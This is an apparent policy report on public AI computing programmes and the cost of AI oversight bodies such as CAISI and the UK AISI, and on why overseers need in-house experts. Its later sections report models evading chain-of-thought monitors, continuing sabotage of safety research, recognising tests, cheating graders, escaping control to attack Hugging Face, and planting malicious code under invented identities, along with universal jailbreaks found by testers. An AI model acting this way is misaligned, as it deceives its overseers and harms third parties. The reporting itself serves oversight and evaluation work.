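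Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion budget request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

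Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, up from $800 million in July (Department of Energy, 2026). Much of this is computing credits and access to AI models, which the mission cannot use to pay scientists' salaries. Google, for example, offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. The companies probably value these gifts at close to their normal prices, which are higher than what the gifts cost them to provide.

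The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that the department brought Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, online in less than a year. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the chipmaker AMD and its partners would supply the machine and the capital, the department would host it, and the two sides would share the computing power. This arrangement gave the government a machine quickly and with little federal money. The department still has to house and run such machines, and it had wanted the $1.2 billion partly to do this for Lux and two other supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice.

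### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an older and much smaller American programme. It is meant to give university researchers computing power and data that usually only companies can afford. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF started a pilot a year later, with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners.

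The NAIRR pilot reached researchers quickly and with little new money because it relied heavily on existing government supercomputers and on donations such as $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Members of both parties introduced a bill to make the programme permanent, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 and again in 2025, but it had not become law by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run an operations centre for NAIRR, with up to $35 million in funding. The centre could share out computing time more efficiently, but $35 million would buy fewer than 800 H100s at the price Berg and Ho assumed, even if none of it went to staff.

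### Europe's gigafactories, from headline to hardware

In Paris in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion of investment in AI. Businesses and investors had already pledged €150 billion of that for projects of their own choosing, so most of InvestAI was a forecast of private spending. The plan also included a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. This part has since become a public programme with rules, deadlines and bidders.

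Companies were keen at first. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes von der Leyen calling the response "overwhelming" that September. But an expression of interest costs a company almost nothing, and the EU could not yet accept bids. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, had no legal mandate for gigafactories until the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150 at the start of 2026. The Commission had planned to open bidding in late 2025, but EuroHPC opened it on 30 July 2026, almost 18 months after the Paris announcement.

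By then the plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a minimum of 75,000 chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or 600,000 in all. The Commission estimated that each site would cost at least €4–5 billion, which is consistent with the €30 billion total.

Only a small part of the €30 billion is certain. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's contribution at up to €500 million for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one. The EU's contributions would total €5 billion, and national governments would provide roughly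 the same amount. But Open Future found a firm EU commitment of only about €1 billion. Most of the rest depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public bodies as an "anchor customer". They will contract to buy computing time rather than build anything themselves, and the winning companies can use those contracts to raise money from investors. This protects taxpayers if a site fails, but it leaves the investors with a lot of risk. In the first phase, a smaller site can receive up to €100 million from the EU, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. An equal national contribution could bring its public revenue to about €200 million, against a cost of at least €4 billion. The investors would have to trust that governments will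 later buy much more from budgets that do not exist yet.

The delay also made one source of public money unavailable. Several member states wanted to pay their share from the EU's Covid recovery fund, which required them to sign contracts by June 2026 and pay out the money by August, but bidding opened a month after the contract deadline. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had warned in March that the deadlines were far too early for such complex projects and asked the Commission to look for a way around them.

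In October 2026 EuroHPC moved its deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the extension to a lack of bids. This is weak evidence of low interest, since the original deadline was then still three weeks away and companies rarely file large bids early. In November Nokia and four other firms announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

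Member states were less ready than the companies. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budget procedures and submit financial commitments. It also told bidders to resubmit everything already in the system, which it would disregard for technical reasons (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidding for the three larger sites closed on 3 December.

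EuroHPC expects the sites to start operating within 18 months of selection. If it chooses the smaller sites by April 2027, they could open around October 2028, 44 months after von der Leyen's speech. Construction would take 18 of those months, and most of the other 26 went on obtaining a legal mandate, writing the tender and waiting for national budgets. A private company can skip most of these steps. xAI reported in 2024 that it had built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although it started with an existing factory building.

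The one advantage of late delivery is that the sites can install newer chips. If each of the 600,000 chips did the work of five H100s, the seven sites would have the equivalent of 3 million H100s, about half of what the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. By late 2028 those developers will probably have many times more. The public bodies would control only the computing time they had paid for.

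### British public computing

Britain has delivered a large AI computer, though it is small by the standards of the leading companies. In September 2023 the government chose the University of Bristol to host a new supercomputer, Isambard-AI, and in November it put the cost at £225 million. The full machine opened in July 2025, less than two years after the site was chosen. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation, which works out at about £41,000 a chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 300 times as many H100s.

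The Conservative government also promised a far more powerful general-purpose supercomputer in Edinburgh. Its Labour successor cancelled that £800 million project in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing. Labour ministers said that the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting the money aside. Labour revived the Edinburgh project ten months later, in June 2025, with up to £750 million from its own spending review.

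The government also promised £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The twentyfold target came from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would hold about 109,000 chips, close to the minimum for one of the larger European gigafactories. They would cost £4.5 billion at Isambard-AI's price, so £1 billion will be enough only if chips provide much more computing for the money. Judging by Nvidia's record since 2016, that is a fairly safe assumption over five years, but it may not hold while chips are scarce.

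The Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million from the same spending review, instead supports British AI companies through investment and access to computing. Its whole budget would buy about 12,000 chips at Isambard-AI's price, so it could not pay for a frontier model. The unit might still help a company that makes something the large developers need, such as a new kind of chip or a specialised model for drug discovery. The break-up of the science and technology department in July 2026 may delay all of these programmes.

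### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want governments not only to buy computers but also to run a shared laboratory that builds advanced AI. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly. The gigafactories will rent out computing time and will not employ their own researchers to train models, so they only loosely fit von der Leyen's description of them as "akin to a CERN for AI".

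Published cost estimates differ about threefold. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated €30–35 billion for the first three years, mostly for computing. It expected European governments to provide much of the money, together with the EU and private partners. CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers, has asked for about €100 billion. CERN itself costs its members just over a billion Swiss francs a year.

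The lower estimate comes to €10–12 billion a year, somewhat less than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. If the laboratory spent 80 percent of €30 billion on hardware at the price Berg and Ho assumed, it could buy about 600,000 H100s, equivalent to a third or so of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025. Newer chips would provide somewhat more computing for the same money. A laboratory of that size could do serious research on safety, new methods or scientific applications, but it would struggle to match the leading companies' models, and its backers would have to decide early whether it should try.

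Pay is one of the main objections. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each, and a public laboratory cannot offer shares. High salaries look affordable, because 1,000 researchers paid an average of €1 million would cost €1 billion a year, about a tenth of the lower estimate. The political problem is harder, because few ministers would want to defend paying an engineer several times a prime minister's salary, and the laboratory would probably need dozens of such people. CERN attracts excellent physicists on ordinary salaries, as supporters can point out, but physicists have to go there to use the world's largest collider. The largest computers for AI research are at companies.

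Procurement rules could be a more serious obstacle. CERN tries to spread its contracts among the countries that fund it, which is reasonable when many firms can make magnets or steel. An AI laboratory would have to buy most of its chips from a few American designers, so some members would get little back for their money. The founding countries could write better rules into a new treaty, but they would have to negotiate and ratify it. CERN's members approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008, whereas an AI chip is out of date in a few years. Isambard-AI and Lux show that a public body can get one machine running within a year or two, but a frontier laboratory would need to do this for every generation of chips, at a higher cost each time.

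The members would also have to agree on who could use the results. CERN publishes its findings, which have little direct commercial or military use. A frontier model could help its owner break into computer networks or design weapons, so the laboratory would have to keep much of its work secret, possibly from some of its members' citizens. The EU has started with a far less ambitious pilot called RAISE, which supports the use of AI in science. The Commission launched it in November 2025 with €107 million from its existing research budget.

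## What an adequate oversight body would cost

According to the most detailed public estimate for the United States, a capable oversight body would cost $67–155 million a year to run, after a larger sum to set it up. That is roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's current appropriation, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest more than $155 million every two hours, on average, in 2026.

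### What the office would have to do

The budget an oversight body needs depends on its job. Here, an adequate body is one that can test each major model before its release, handle the model's weights securely, research better test methods, and advise the government in an emergency. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

The cost of testing before release depends mainly on staff time and the number of models released. Companies choose their own release dates, so an office staffed for an average month will fall behind in a busy one. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a rough idea of the cost per model. With $27 million a year for CAISI, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. With $11 million, it expected four, rising to five. That is $2–3.5 million a report,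 although CAISI does other work with the same money. Twelve reports a year would probably still miss some major models, since the plan covers Chinese developers as well as American ones.

The office can run many tests by sending questions to a model that stays on its developer's computers. Other tests require access to the model's weights, and for those the office has to run the model on its own machines. This gives foreign spies a second place to steal the model from, so the office has to pay for a secure building, isolated networks and guards.

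Research on test methods needs specialists who can work for months without interruption. It is easy to neglect because, unlike a model's release, it usually has no set date. NIST wanted to add $16 million to CAISI's budget, with $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

Emergency advice needs little equipment, but the people giving it must have security clearances, know the latest models well and be able to drop their other work. The oversight body would therefore have to pay for more staff than routine testing requires.

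### The CAISI+ estimate

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo, proposed an enlarged "CAISI+" that would do all of this. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80–150 technical staff. Between 40 and 60 percent of all staff would work on evaluations and other technical research, and another 25 to 35 percent on security, including attempts to misuse models.

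CAISI+ would need only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, because running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. Meta, for example, used 16,000 H100 chips to train one of its Llama models. At the $45,000 per H100 that Berg and Ho assumed, the chips for CAISI+ would cost about $6 million to $23 million, less than a tenth of the set-up cost.

Most of the remaining set-up money would presumably go on the building and its security. The memo calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from the RAND research institute. A facility at that level could withstand attacks by the most capable states. The memo also cites a warning from Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough to prevent theft by such states. If that is right, nobody has yet built a facility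 of this kind, so the set-up estimate deserves less confidence than the estimate of running costs.

Dividing the running costs by the number of technical staff gives a rough cost per person:

$67 million ÷ 80 ≈ $840,000

$155 million ÷ 150 ≈ $1.03 million

This assumes that the smaller budget goes with the smaller staff and the larger budget with the larger one. If not, the cost could be anywhere from about $450,000 to $1.9 million. These figures include a share of the office's other expenses, such as administrators, electricity and security, so they are far higher than anyone's salary.

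NIST's request implies a lower cost, about $550,000 per technical post. It would add $16 million and 34 posts, 29 of them technical. Pay and benefits make up only a third of the increase, partly because NIST expected the new posts to be vacant, on average, for a quarter of the first year. The other large items are research contracts ($3.0 million), outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million).

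At $550,000 each, 80–150 technical staff would cost $44–83 million a year. The CAISI+ figure is higher, probably because it includes a highly secure facility and pay that can compete better with AI companies.

Set-up also adds a lot to the office's cost in the early years. The Federation of American Scientists recommended authorising the office for five years at first. Setting it up and running it for that long would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, or roughly $100–210 million a year.

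The memo allowed at least 18 months to reach full capacity, with a target of early 2027. Construction of the secure facility would start only after the first year. CAISI's appropriation has not grown since the memo was written, so the 2027 target is no longer realistic.

### What Congress has provided

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the congressional instructions for 2026, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow the instructions.

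CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that finances improvements to agencies' computer systems. Transformer counts half the loan in each of two years, which brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. The loan can pay for equipment or a temporary project, but it's a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, the only part of NIST for which it sought a programme increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million, apparently because it includes an adjustment for inflation across NIST's AI work.

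The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended much less, up to $15 million. That total also has to cover a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location, so CAISI's testers would not get all of the extra $5 million. The same plan would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14 percent from its 2026 level, and CAISI relies on NIST for its offices and administration.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft bill for the Commerce Department on 12 November. A week later, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled. In early December, CAISI was still funded under the same stopgap law as the Department of Energy and had no larger appropriation for 2027.

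Other bills would only authorise funding. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The six-year total of $120 million is less than the lowest estimate for setting up CAISI+. The law would also expire five years after it took effect, probably before the end of fiscal 2032.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is too little. In June 2026 he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The $20 million cap that Transformer described may also have contributed to the withdrawal. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure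 advanced by House Science* (2026).

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, includes the same figure. At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". The administration requested about a quarter of Obernolte's figure.

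| Source of the figure | Amount a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024–2026 | $10 million | Provided by Congress |
| Appropriation plus half the loan, 2026 | $15 million | Available to CAISI |
| House committee, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Recommendation |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Proposed authorisation |
| Administration, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Request |
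| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Proposed authorisation |
| CAISI+, running costs only | $67–155 million | Estimate |

### The British and European budgets

Press reports disagree about how much more Britain spends. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. They differ because Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's budget, for a total of $15 million, while ABC News counts only the $10 million appropriation. Transformer's ratio implies a little under $90 million for AISI, and ABC News's implies about $80 million. A British budget of $85 million (about £65 million at $1.30 to the pound) would fit both reports, at 5.7 times the larger American figure and 8.5 times the smaller one.

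The Federation of American Scientists had earlier put the ratio at roughly ten to one. But the £100 million its memo lists for AISI was the institute's initial funding, so it is a poor comparison with one year's American appropriation.

The EU's AI Office is harder to compare with CAISI or AISI. It belongs to a larger department of the European Commission, which pays its officials and funds many other digital programmes. It also has to enforce a law and may fine companies, so it needs lawyers to prepare cases and defend them in court. CAISI and AISI have no such expense. A budget adequate for CAISI could therefore be too small for the AI Office, even if both tested the same models equally well.

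Britain's AISI is the best available evidence that an office can do useful work on a budget similar to the running budget proposed for CAISI+. AISI's budget is towards the lower end of the $67–155 million range. But AISI is a poor guide to the set-up cost, because it grew over several years and the American proposal includes a facility secure enough to hold the weights of leading models.

### Would more money help?

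Some evidence suggests that a better-funded oversight body would find more weaknesses in AI models. Developers publish a document with each major model, describing the model's risks and the tests it went through. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. This comparison is fairer than most because the two offices were examining some of the same companies' models. But money may not be the whole explanation. The White House had sidelined CAISI and removed its new director after four days, and a company's document may leave out findings that a government wants to keep secret.

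At the July hearing, Obernolte raised a more alarming incident. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The case shows why a government might want its own experts on call, but a larger CAISI could have caught the problem only if it had tested that model in similar conditions.

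OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. In an April letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of the House also asked for an increase. Few people in Washington seem to argue openly that $10 million is enough, and the harder disagreement is over how much to add and who should pay.

Obernolte's caution is a reasonable argument for going slowly. Nobody has run an American office on this scale, and the CAISI+ range, $67 million to $155 million, is wide. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department study how much money CAISI needs but would not require it to. Even the low figure is far above CAISI's current $10 million, so this uncertainty is a better reason to raise the budget in stages than to leave it unchanged. CAISI also could not hire 100 specialists in a year. If its budget jumped to $100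 million, much of the money might go unspent, and Congress could take that as proof that CAISI had never needed it.

A smaller funding increase would probably change less than it seems. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". At $550,000 per technical post, an extra $10 million would pay for about 18 people. That might be enough to add one good testing team, but not to build a secure facility or keep a separate group ready for emergencies.

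CAISI could save on buildings by borrowing computers from the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already handle nuclear secrets. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that CAISI start this way and permanently keep the department's computers as extra capacity for less sensitive tests. The saving could be large, since the department usually spends $400–600 million to build a supercomputing facility and CAISI needs only a few hundred chips.

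But a laboratory's computers have other users, and an urgent AI test might have to wait unless CAISI had an agreement that gave it priority. Companies would also have to trust the laboratory with their model weights. The memo concluded that without a sufficiently secure cluster CAISI could not safely host leading models, which would severely limit its evaluations. Borrowing would therefore make the first few years cheaper but might only postpone the largest expense. It would also do little to reduce running costs, because the national laboratories can't spare many AI evaluators.

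### Making industry pay

An oversight budget of $100 million would be a small expense for the companies that CAISI tests. Five developers sharing it equally would pay $20 million each. Several American regulators already raise much of their income from fees, including the Patent and Trademark Office, which is in the same department as CAISI. The House Appropriations Committee expects the office to collect $5.16 billion in fees in 2027, enough to cover its whole budget.

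The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example of a regulator funded partly by fees. It has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992, and the fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human medicines. A full application costs more than $4 million. In return, the FDA agreed to review deadlines. It hired more reviewers, and decisions became much faster. An AI company waiting to release a model might well agree to pay a similar fee in return for a prompt decision.

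Deadlines can also put pressure on reviewers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. Critics also object that the agency negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, which gives companies a say in how their regulator works. Deadline pressure could be worse in AI, where companies may expect a decision within days or weeks.

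The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Operating plants pay annual fees, and companies pay by the hour for reviews of their applications. This spares taxpayers most of the cost, but when reactors close, the remaining ones each pay a larger share of the commission's fixed costs. Hourly charges are also the greatest burden for small companies with unusual designs, because unfamiliar technology takes longer to review. Partly for this reason, Congress lowered the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors in 2024.

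An AI oversight body funded by fees would have far fewer payers than the patent office, which has hundreds of thousands, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five companies paid equal fees and one merged with another or stopped building such models, the oversight body would lose a fifth of its income unless it raised the others' fees. A charge for each model would also tempt companies to describe a major new model as a minor update.

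A fee based on company size would avoid some of these problems. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income. But a fee capped at a share of profits would raise little from an AI developer that was still losing money, however dangerous its models were. Revenue or spending on computing would be a steadier basis. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes no such fee for developers of general-purpose models.

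CAISI could not start charging fees on its own. US agencies normally have to give the money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it. The Senate's draft bill for 2027, for example, allows the Commerce Department's trade agency to keep $12 million in fees, out of a total of $590 million. H.R. 9363 has no similar provision for CAISI.

CAISI would also need some way to compel developers to pay a fee. Drug companies pay the FDA because they can't sell a new medicine without its approval. CAISI has no such power over AI developers, so a company that disliked the fee could withdraw from testing. The Great American AI Act draft would instead shift costs to industry by requiring frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI. Developers would presumably pay the auditors, and CAISI would need money only to license and supervise them. The auditors would then depend for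 their income on the companies they audit, much as accounting firms do.

Some of CAISI's work has no natural customer. Chinese developers will not pay an American office to look for weaknesses in their models, and CAISI cannot bill a company for warning the president about an attack. Research on test methods benefits every developer, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Even if CAISI charged fees for testing American models, Congress would have to fund much of this work through appropriations.

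## Why overseers need technical staff of their own

AI specialists are scarce and expensive. An oversight body could employ fewer of them if it trusted the companies' own tests or paid outsiders to check them. The case for in-house expertise, meaning technical knowledge held by a government's own employees, goes as follows:

1. AI companies know far more about their models than governments do.
2. The companies have reasons to present their models favourably.
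3. Checking their claims takes skills close to those used to build the models.
4. A government can't buy in all of those skills without creating new conflicts of interest.
5. An overseer therefore needs some of them among its own employees.

The conclusion is only that overseers need some of the skills in-house, so a person could accept the whole argument and still want outsiders to do most of the testing.

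### What the companies know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows much more than the other, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not. Regulators often have this problem. They base rules and approvals on facts that come mainly from the companies they regulate, which gives those companies a lot of influence over the result.

The gap is wide in frontier AI because competing developers keep their methods and results secret. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes the briefings American policymakers get as infrequent, high-level and sanitised. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Companies may also say nothing about models they use only internally. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier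 and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposed that the president survey the leading developers about such models every quarter under the Defense Production Act. But the government would learn only what the companies believe about their models, and officials would still have to judge whether those beliefs were correct.

Outsiders often can't repeat the companies' tests either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with them. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Simula found that nobody outside the company could reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because they depended on private test software, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

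A government office can also know things that the companies don't. Developers see little of their rivals' unreleased models, but AISI can run the same test on several of them. One of its tests is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In 10 attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 completed it seven times, Anthropic's Mythos 5 six times, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 twice and the Chinese model Kimi K3 once. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026).

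### Favourable reporting and regulatory capture

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to sell it soon, and a bad safety result can delay the launch. The company can make the model look better without lying, by choosing which tests to run, which older models to compare it with, and which results to put in the summary. Simula found that Anthropic had disclosed several ways in which Mythos 5 was less safe than earlier models, but had placed them under a reassuring headline. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-5.5.

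OpenAI's account of a test by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, is another example. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 that it did not treat its measurement as robust. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. That may be correct, but it is about the most favourable explanation available, and a reader could judge it only by seeing records of the model's attempts.

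Still, both companies published findings that reflected badly on them, and Anthropic printed AISI's conclusions in AISI's own words. Critics can also exaggerate. Simula reports that AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from an artificial test in which AISI gave the model a record of sabotage already under way to see whether it would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued in 14 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. When AISI gave it research tasks without that record, it did not sabotage any of them. Officials who read only the company's summary would probably worry too little about this result, or too much if they read only the critics' summary.

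Relying on companies for information can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Lobbying and the prospect of well-paid industry jobs can cause capture, but it can also happen without anyone behaving badly, because an agency that gets all its facts and analysis from an industry will tend to see problems the way the industry does. In-house experts give the agency a second source of facts, though they do little to protect it from political pressure.

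### Reading a safety report

If a company reports that its model scored poorly on a test of a dangerous ability, an official has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the company tested it badly.

Anthropic's tests of "chain-of-thought control" show how difficult this can be. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers scan this text for signs of bad intentions. The scan is less reliable if a model can control what it writes. In a published test of this ability, researchers ask a model hard questions and give it a rule for its reasoning, such as never using a certain word. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model would struggle to hide a plan.

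Anthropic had tested an earlier model, Opus 4.8, with the instructions that came with the published test. AISI warned the company that scores could depend heavily on the wording, and it supplied its own instructions. When Anthropic tried both versions, Mythos 5 scored much higher with AISI's, and its score rose more than any other model's. In AISI's own run, Mythos 5 followed the rule 64 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that testing with the default instructions could substantially understate what Mythos 5 could do.

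To catch such a problem, a reader first has to consider what the model would score if it had the ability but the testers had failed to bring it out. The reader then has to check the instructions, tools and computing power the model was given, and change them to see whether the score moves. Related results can also help. In a different Anthropic test, Mythos 5 almost never completed a hidden harmful task without a monitoring model noticing, but a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2 percent. The reader also needs the transcripts, because a model that refused or misread the task gets the same zero as one that tried and failed. IFP notes that this can mean going through hundreds of pages for a single evaluation.

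A small number of attempts adds to the uncertainty. A model with a one-in-ten chance of completing an attack has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, but Mythos 5 failed it. AISI drew no strong conclusion about whether Mythos 5 could attack such systems.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. OpenAI dropped an older test of research ability partly because the model could not have solved some of the problems under the test conditions. Faults can also raise scores. When CAISI searched its own records for cheating, it found models that had fooled the automatic grader and others that had looked up answers online. In one case, the models found an answer that CAISI had mistakenly left in a configuration file. CAISI built an AI tool to search the records, but people still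 had to check the cases of successful cheating it reported.

Tests of safeguards can also go out of date. In an early experiment, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking methods much better than the previous version, but did far worse against new attacks that CAISI had written specifically for it. Someone who could only rerun old tests would have missed this weakness.

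Newer models are also harder to test, because they can often recognise a test. AISI showed models pairs of records, each made up of a real record and an artificial copy, and asked which was real. Mythos 5 was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.7. A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave differently with real users.

Checking a company's claims takes much of the same knowledge as building models, but it doesn't require experience of training a frontier model from scratch. The work needs people who can write software around a model, design experiments and interpret odd results. A good researcher from a university or a security firm could learn to do it.

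The testers also need to be good at security. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in cyber tests in 2026, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. A person rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but a less careful testing team could cause the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent.

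### What government testers have found

AISI's best-known findings are about safeguards against the use of AI for hacking. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests.

According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some of them worked for long hacking tasks, and the model appeared to keep its full abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to find more like them. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, and its fixes cut the success rate of the best attack from that search to zero.

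AISI took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably. Anthropic had also set up a public competition to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

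The comparison makes AISI look better than it should, because the competitors could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked them. AISI warned against using its timings to measure how strong the safeguards were. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations inside access much like AISI's, but its report gives too little detail on their findings to rank the testers. Still, a small government team found serious weaknesses that two well-funded companies had missed, and it told both companies about them.

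CAISI's published evaluations are mostly about Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American one on almost every test and was far easier to hijack. Later that year, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, as similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

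CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, despite the halt to CAISI's own publications the month before. The model had been out for only a week, and Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 hacking tasks, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average. CAISI cautioned that its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability rested on those tasks alone and was less certain than its estimates for other models.

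These assessments matter because neither Chinese developers nor their American competitors are neutral judges of Chinese models. Assessors also need little help from the developer once a model's weights are public. Assessing American models depends more on the developer's cooperation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its next model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI before release. Ticong points out that AISI therefore lost the chance to test the model while the company could still change its safeguards before launch.

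### Self-testing and the Boeing 737 MAX

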